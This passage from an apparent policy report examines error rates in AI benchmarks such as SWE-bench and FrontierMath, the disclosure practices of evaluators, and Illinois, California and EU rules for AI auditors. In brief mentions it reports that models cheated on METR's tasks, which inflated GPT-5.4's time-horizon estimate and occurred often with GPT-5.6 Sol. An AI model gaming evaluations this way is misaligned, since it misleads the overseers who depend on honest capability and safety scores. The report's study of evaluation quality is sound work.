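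At least 16% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks were broken, compared with about 30% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, so the replacement may well have been worse. We can't be sure, because OpenAI searched SWE-bench Pro more thoroughly. The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified isn't comparable with the 30%, because it is a share of the audited tasks only. In the second audit, neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed. A random sample of those would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

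The engineers found low-coverage tests, which allow incomplete fixes to pass, in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%. The agents were useful for choosing where to look, but OpenAI would have underestimated the problem if it had relied on them alone.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians, using funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample, and *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that about 1 in 20 problems had errors that needed correcting.

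In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the error rate estimated at launch as 7% and the rate of known, uncorrected errors as 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch had people review the problems thoroughly before it published new scores. It released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the 350 problems in the original version.

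The second reviews in 2024 used a random sample, so they avoided the selection problem in the SWE-bench audit. But they could only count the errors the second reviewers noticed, so a low error rate could reflect weak checking as well as good problems. For example, if a third of the problems were faulty and a second reviewer spotted only 15% of the faults, the reviews would find errors in 5% of the problems, and the benchmark would look nearly clean. The real numbers will differ, partly because Epoch added problems after the launch and the 42% may include less serious errors.

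The reviewers understandably missed many errors, because confirming an answer may require a mathematician to solve the problem from scratch, and few people have several days to spare for each one. A model that can solve the problem provides a second answer with much less effort. Reviewers can then start with the problems where the model's answer differs from the official one.

Epoch's low estimate of the error rate also affected its conclusion about what AI could solve. In October 2025, Epoch had found that 57% of the problems in the three easier tiers had been solved at least once by some model, and guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to no more than 70%. It allowed 10% for errors, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for current models. If about a third of the problems were unsolvable as written or had wrong official answers,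 those errors could account for the entire 30% that Epoch expected to stay unsolved. After the correction, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, which means that errors in the benchmark had made the models look less capable than they were.

The audits covered different parts of the three benchmarks, so only the last column compares like with like, and even there the searches were not equally thorough:

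| Benchmark | What the audit covered | Flawed items | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 of 500 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter | 200 or 249 of 731 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review, then human review | 147 of 350 | 42% |

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark can have a correct answer to every question and still not measure what its creators claim. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers looked for this problem in 445 language-model benchmarks. The benchmarks came from papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences, so they had already passed peer review.

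Around half of the tests try to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and generally accepted definition. If a company reports that its model scores 90% for harmlessness, a reader needs to know whether that means refusing dangerous requests, avoiding insults or something else. Some tests also mix abilities together. A model may solve a logic puzzle but lose the point for writing the answer in the wrong format, so the score partly measures how well it follows formatting instructions.

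Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. The others gave readers little help in telling a real difference from chance. A conference reviewer can spot both weaknesses from the manuscript alone, so the reviewers either missed them or did not consider them serious enough to reject the papers.

The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish only on their own websites. Those have had no conference review, so they could easily be worse, though experts spent far more time per question on some of them than on a typical academic benchmark.

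### How far two committees agree

In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested its peer review by giving 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review. A similar experiment in 2014 had given much the same result.

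The two figures are consistent because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so most of the agreement between the committees is on papers they both rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 23 of 100 papers and they disagree on 22. Each has then accepted 11 papers that the other rejected, about half of its list.

The experiment, now five years old, shows that a paper's acceptance at a good conference depends a lot on who reads it. It did not measure how many errors reviewers missed, since two committees can notice the same flaw and disagree about whether it matters, or disagree about whether the topic is interesting. The reviews themselves are a better guide than acceptance to whether an evaluation is sound. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers, without the reviewers' names.

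NeurIPS now has a separate track for evaluations and datasets. It asks reviewers to check which claims about AI systems the work supports, under what assumptions and with what limits (NeurIPS, 2026). This addresses the main weakness that Bean and colleagues found. For a new benchmark, reviewers should assess how the authors chose and designed the tasks, and whether another team could rerun it. Reviewers must be able to get the data without asking the authors personally. They also receive an automated report on whether the links work and the documentation is complete, but they must judge the quality of the documentation themselves.

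Researchers who submit an evaluation tool to NeurIPS normally have to supply code that runs. Those who submit a more analytical paper can leave the code out if they explain why, and the reviewer then decides whether the paper gives enough detail to judge its claims. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material or work through a sample of the test questions, so a reviewer could do everything NeurIPS asks and still approve a benchmark in which a third of the answers are wrong. In 2026, reviewers had four weeks for their initial reviews.

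Reviewers on this track also may not use language models, mainly because submissions are confidential. The rule is reasonable, but it excludes the kind of help that led Epoch to the FrontierMath errors. NeurIPS could instead ask authors to run an AI-assisted check before they submit and to report what it flagged and how they dealt with it. The guidelines already give researchers more reason to look for other people's errors, because they treat audits of existing evaluations as a publishable type of contribution in their own right and value careful negative results.

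### Why safety reports are harder to correct later

The fault rates of 16%, 30% and 42% can't be assumed to hold for safety evaluations, because the tasks differ and an evaluator with 40 of them can study each one more closely than Epoch could study 350 difficult mathematics problems. But the same kinds of fault do occur. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable, which can make a report on dangerous abilities falsely reassuring. METR found faulty tasks of this sort in its own evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An audit of the tasks also won't detect some other problems, such as an evaluator drawing too strong a conclusion from the score, or a model cheating as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

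Errors in benchmarks become easier to find over time because companies run the same tasks on one model after another. If every good model fails the same task, the task may be broken. An evaluator with a single unreleased model can't easily tell a broken task from a hard one. Having a skilled person complete every task under the same conditions as the model helps, but this is expensive for tasks that take days.

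Outsiders can also download SWE-bench Verified and examine the tasks, and OpenAI published the 2024 reviewers' ratings along with it. Epoch kept all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems private, so few outsiders could look for mistakes. OpenAI had unusual access because it owned the 300 questions it had commissioned and could see all but 50 of the solutions. Safety evaluators usually have to keep their tasks private too.

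The hardest part of these checks to reproduce is the time available for them. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the benchmark's release, and Epoch corrected FrontierMath 19 months after its release. Both benchmarks were still in use, so new scores could replace the old ones. A report on an unreleased model informs a decision that a company may make within weeks. If an auditor finds the broken tool in the invented 40-task example a year and a half later, the model will have been on the market for most of that time.

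A late correction is still useful because it can show that a developer should add safeguards to a model people still use, and it stops evaluators from repeating the mistake on the next model. AI tools for finding errors have improved so quickly that rechecking a 2024 report would probably reveal problems its original reviewers had no practical way to find. Rechecking is possible only if the evaluator has kept the tasks, the logs and the exact version of the test software, and if its contract allows someone else to see them later. OpenAI's published confidentiality clause could prevent that for model versions that are never released to the public.

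Before publication, an evaluator could set a date for a second review and name a person to receive reports of errors. If it later has to correct the report, it can follow Epoch's example with FrontierMath. Epoch said how many problems it had changed or removed and kept the old version online next to the new one.

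## Rules for evaluators and auditors in Illinois, California and the EU

The errors in SWE-bench and FrontierMath were found because someone rechecked the experts' work. Most readers of an evaluation report can't do that, so they need to know who the evaluators were, who chose and paid them, and how much access they had. Evaluators have often left this information out. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors, and the EU has a code of practice with rules on outside evaluators. The laws and the code cover developers' obligations to evaluators in much more detail than the consequences for an evaluator who does the job badly.

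### What 20 evaluation reports disclosed

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. To see how much of this information evaluators already disclosed, they read 20 reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. For each feature, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

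| Feature of an audit card | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope and goal of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| How | Procedures and interpretation of scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the model, time, computing power, funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were selected and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent review, contact details, ways to request corrections | 1.10 |

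The 20 reports averaged 0.15, for a total of three points. Three reports gave minimal information on selection and pay, and the other 17 gave none. All three were developers' papers about their own models, one from Cohere and two from Google. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI all scored zero. Readers need this information most when an outsider writes the report, because they can guess who paid when a developer evaluates its own model.

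The score for review is less reassuring than it looks, because Staufer and colleagues measured how openly a report described its circumstances, not how good they were. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and justified this, would score 2, while a carefully reviewed report that didn't mention the review could score 0. The category also covers contact details and summaries for non-technical readers, so we can't work out from the average of 1.10 how many of the 20 reports an independent expert had read.

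The sample is also too old to include METR's more recent reports on OpenAI's models, which open with a note on the company's right of approval and would probably score higher.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what evaluators should disclose. A report should state the claim the test supports, such as that a model has a certain ability or that a safeguard resists a certain attack. It should describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the time and computing power budgeted, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance. It should also explain how the evaluators looked for effects that could distort the score.

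Two of OpenAI's examples show why these details matter. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating. When UK AISI gave models ten times as many tokens in a simulated cyberattack, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score from the smaller budget would have been a lower limit on what the models could do, and OpenAI wants such scores reported as lower limits.

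OpenAI lists broken tasks, including those with unreliable tools, among the distortions and recommends that evaluators look through samples of the runs every time. Doing so would very likely have exposed the fault in the invented 40-task example, where a broken tool affected 10 of the 28 failures. A random sample of five failures would include at least one of those ten about 91% of the time.

The playbook is good technical advice, but it doesn't cover how the evaluator was chosen, who paid, or whether the company approved the text. An evaluator could follow all of it without telling readers about the approval clause in OpenAI's contracts.

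OpenAI also asks those who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable because a model tested with poor software will look weaker than it is. But the company under evaluation is then helping to choose the method, so readers should know which parts of the set-up came from OpenAI.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called it the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. The audit rule covers "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet this definition.

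The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts on the safety of such models. No public body approves auditors in advance, so in practice the developer judges the auditor's competence when it picks one. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result.

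The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety rules. Developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report with each new model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), that report summarises the risk assessments and how much third-party evaluators were involved in them.

A compliance audit can miss a bad test. Suppose the invented 40-task test is part of a developer's own framework. The developer runs it with the broken tool, records 30% and releases the model without the extra safeguards. The developer has followed its framework, so the auditor could honestly report substantial compliance. The auditor would find the fault only by reading the failed runs, not just the paperwork.

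The Act would allow this, because it entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. However, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Under these conditions, an auditor could still spot the same error message in ten logs, but would struggle to reanalyse thousands of logs.

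The auditor's report must cover much of what Staufer and colleagues found missing. It must name the people involved and describe their conflicts of interest, their method and the information they examined, and the lead auditor must sign it. It doesn't have to give the fee or explain how the developer chose the auditor.

The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit.

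The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the rule covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only developers can be penalized under this Act. An auditor who certifies a non-compliant company therefore faces no penalty under it, though other laws still apply.

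A bad audit could help a developer defend itself against an accusation of making false statements. The Act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer could cite the auditor's favourable report as a reason for believing its statement was true.

Illinois will have to wait for its first audit results. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the framework and audit duties both start on the same day in 2028, so an auditor who began work that January would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

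### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with California's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. To register, an auditor provides contact details, a list of certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The process resembles a completeness check, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration number in all advertisements for these audits, and the OECD's experience with its catalogue suggests that some will advertise registration as an endorsement anyway.

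The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count.
- It may not audit a system or process that it materially helped to design or run.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while they are working on the audit.
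- They may not audit matters for which they had material responsibility as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the third rule, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets an auditor apply for a job at the company within days of signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants don't have to follow these particular rules if they comply with their own profession's standards.

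The report goes to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it. It must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years, which would help an investigator much more than the public.

California at least has a sanction for auditors. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Removal would end the auditor's business in this kind of audit. But the agency must first give the auditor a chance to contest the removal or fix the problem. The sanction also depends on someone noticing a bad audit, and the audit report may never become public.

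The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. It must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge market rates, but can't accept a fee that depends on its findings. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor record-keeping.

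An IVO will report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but not on what it found at particular companies. The law doesn't specify what an IVO must examine, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included a state commission that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law has no commission.

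Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. The main incentive to use it is legal. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that the system was audited under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors, while California will register auditors even though its new laws don't require audits. An Illinois developer could use a Californian designation as evidence of its auditor's competence, but the Illinois Act doesn't require it to choose a designated organisation. In December 2026, one of California's deadlines was still more than a year away and the other more than two years away. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. DLA Piper mentions two candidates for such requirements: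 a draft federal bill that would license verification organisations and require large developers to use them, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

### The EU code: outside evaluators, with two exemptions

The EU's Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show this in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Illinois developers will not have this choice. The Act's duties are compulsory whether or not a company signs, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

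According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the Code must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. These evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They are more likely than an Illinois auditor to encounter a broken tool, because they examine the model itself while the auditor examines the company's compliance.

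A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it means the shortage reduces outside checking without any company breaking the rules.

Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, but it is hard to say what that means. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises that signatories will often have to adopt at least the "state of the art". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make the standard more precise with three levels:

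- At level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, and they receive minimal information about it. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for minor updates and low-risk models.
- At level 2, they also get a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. This might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
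- At level 3, they can inspect the model's internal calculations in full and retrain it, with comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

They believe that level 2 corresponds to the state of the art under the Code, but the Commission doesn't have to agree. They also treat time as part of access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest evaluations last more than 20 working days. An evaluator who has less than a week and finds a broken tool on the fourth day may not have time to fix it and repeat the test.

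Signatories send a model report to the Commission's AI Office, including any reports from outside evaluators that confidentiality permits. They must publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see less than in Illinois. The Commission can fine a company that breaches its duties under the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a much larger penalty than $1 million, but it too applies to the developer. Evaluators don't sign the Code, so they can't be penalised under it for bad work.

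### AI Assurance Levels

An "independent audit" could mean two weeks of reading company documents or a year of testing with full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They use the best current practice and rely heavily on information from the company. | A particular system has the reported properties, if the company's information was correct. |
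| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. | The company manages its risks as reported, with fewer of its claims taken on trust. |
| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted. This is not yet feasible. | The findings about the whole company are well supported, but serious deception remains possible. |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out deception that would matter to the result. This is not yet feasible. | The findings hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditors. |

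Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's reviews of Anthropic's early risk reports would probably be closest to AAL-1, because METR had to accept several important statements in good faith.

A level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor, and readers should trust that conclusion more than a favourable one at AAL-1. Companies would be tempted to advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety rating, so the level should always appear with the finding.

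Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their models and the surrounding software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they recommend new reviews after a major release or serious incident. Illinois requires only one audit a year, and a developer could release several models between audits.

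Some of the proposal's co-authors have an interest in it. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became standard, and of Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of that bill. But the paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, which would make carelessness riskier for auditors. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

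### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but like OpenAI's rule on payments to evaluators, the ban doesn't remove the auditor's hope of another contract. This is a bigger problem in AI than in ordinary accounting because there are so few large developers. If an auditor has four of them as clients and each pays the same fee, it loses a quarter of its income when one takes offense and leaves.

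There are still good arguments for letting developers pay. They create the risk and can afford the audits, which spares taxpayers the cost. A private market can also grow quickly, and it needs to because Illinois left only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState. An auditor with many kinds of clients would depend less on each one, though such firms may know less about advanced AI.

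Donations let METR avoid charging developers a fee, but it still depends on them for permission to see unreleased models. Donors may also lose interest or have their own investments in AI companies.

Another option is for developers to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to assign the auditors. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, and it could collect audit fees the same way. An auditor who reported unfavorable findings would then still get paid and couldn't lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

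It is difficult to decide who should control the body that assigns auditors. Developers on its board might collectively prefer lenient auditors. Government officials running it could go easy on a company that is important to the economy, or use an audit to punish one they dislike. Keeping the industry out is also hard. California's law, for example, requires the working groups that advise the agency on standards to include engineers from AI companies.

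Public bodies also have limited capacity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, and the registry doesn't pay for audits. A public auditor would need more money than that, and would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies can pay far more.

Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than who pays. If developers paid into a fund but still picked the auditor, an auditor who wanted to be picked again would have the same reason to be lenient. If an independent body assigned auditors and the developer paid them a fixed fee, most of that reason would disappear. A sensible first step would be for the body to assign auditors from a vetted list and let the developer object to a specific conflict of interest or security problem. Brundage and colleagues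 propose weaker measures with the same aim, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

### Liability for a bad audit

None of these rules gives someone harmed by an AI system a new right to sue the auditor who approved it. Making auditors liable would give them a strong reason to read the logs. But a non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe, and might refuse the most important audits or add so many reservations to its reports that nobody could use them. Liability would hurt small evaluators most, and there are already too few evaluators in the field.

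Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise: the law would protect auditors who act in good faith, but only if they have followed established best practice. This would protect an auditor who read a reasonable sample of failed runs and missed a subtle fault, but not one who never opened the logs. The profession has not yet agreed on what a reasonable sample is. Until it does, removal from a register is probably the most practical penalty. California's system acts only after a complaint, so this penalty works only if someone rechecks a sample of finished audits.

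### Voluntary pledges

In 2026, AI companies also made voluntary pledges on outside auditors and on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. METR's team inside Anthropic, whose findings the company can't veto, shows that such an arrangement can go further than the law and start before 2028.

Anthropic could end METR's access, for instance after a damaging report, and would mainly risk its reputation, whereas an Illinois developer that refused an audit would break the law, even if the fine was small. A company can also fulfil a vague promise of an "outside auditor" by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow assignment, but the Illinois Act sets minimum requirements for the auditor's independence and access and for the contents of the report.

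From 2028, Illinois can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, which must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer included a promise to use embedded evaluators in its framework, the Attorney General could enforce it. The developer could still remove the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.
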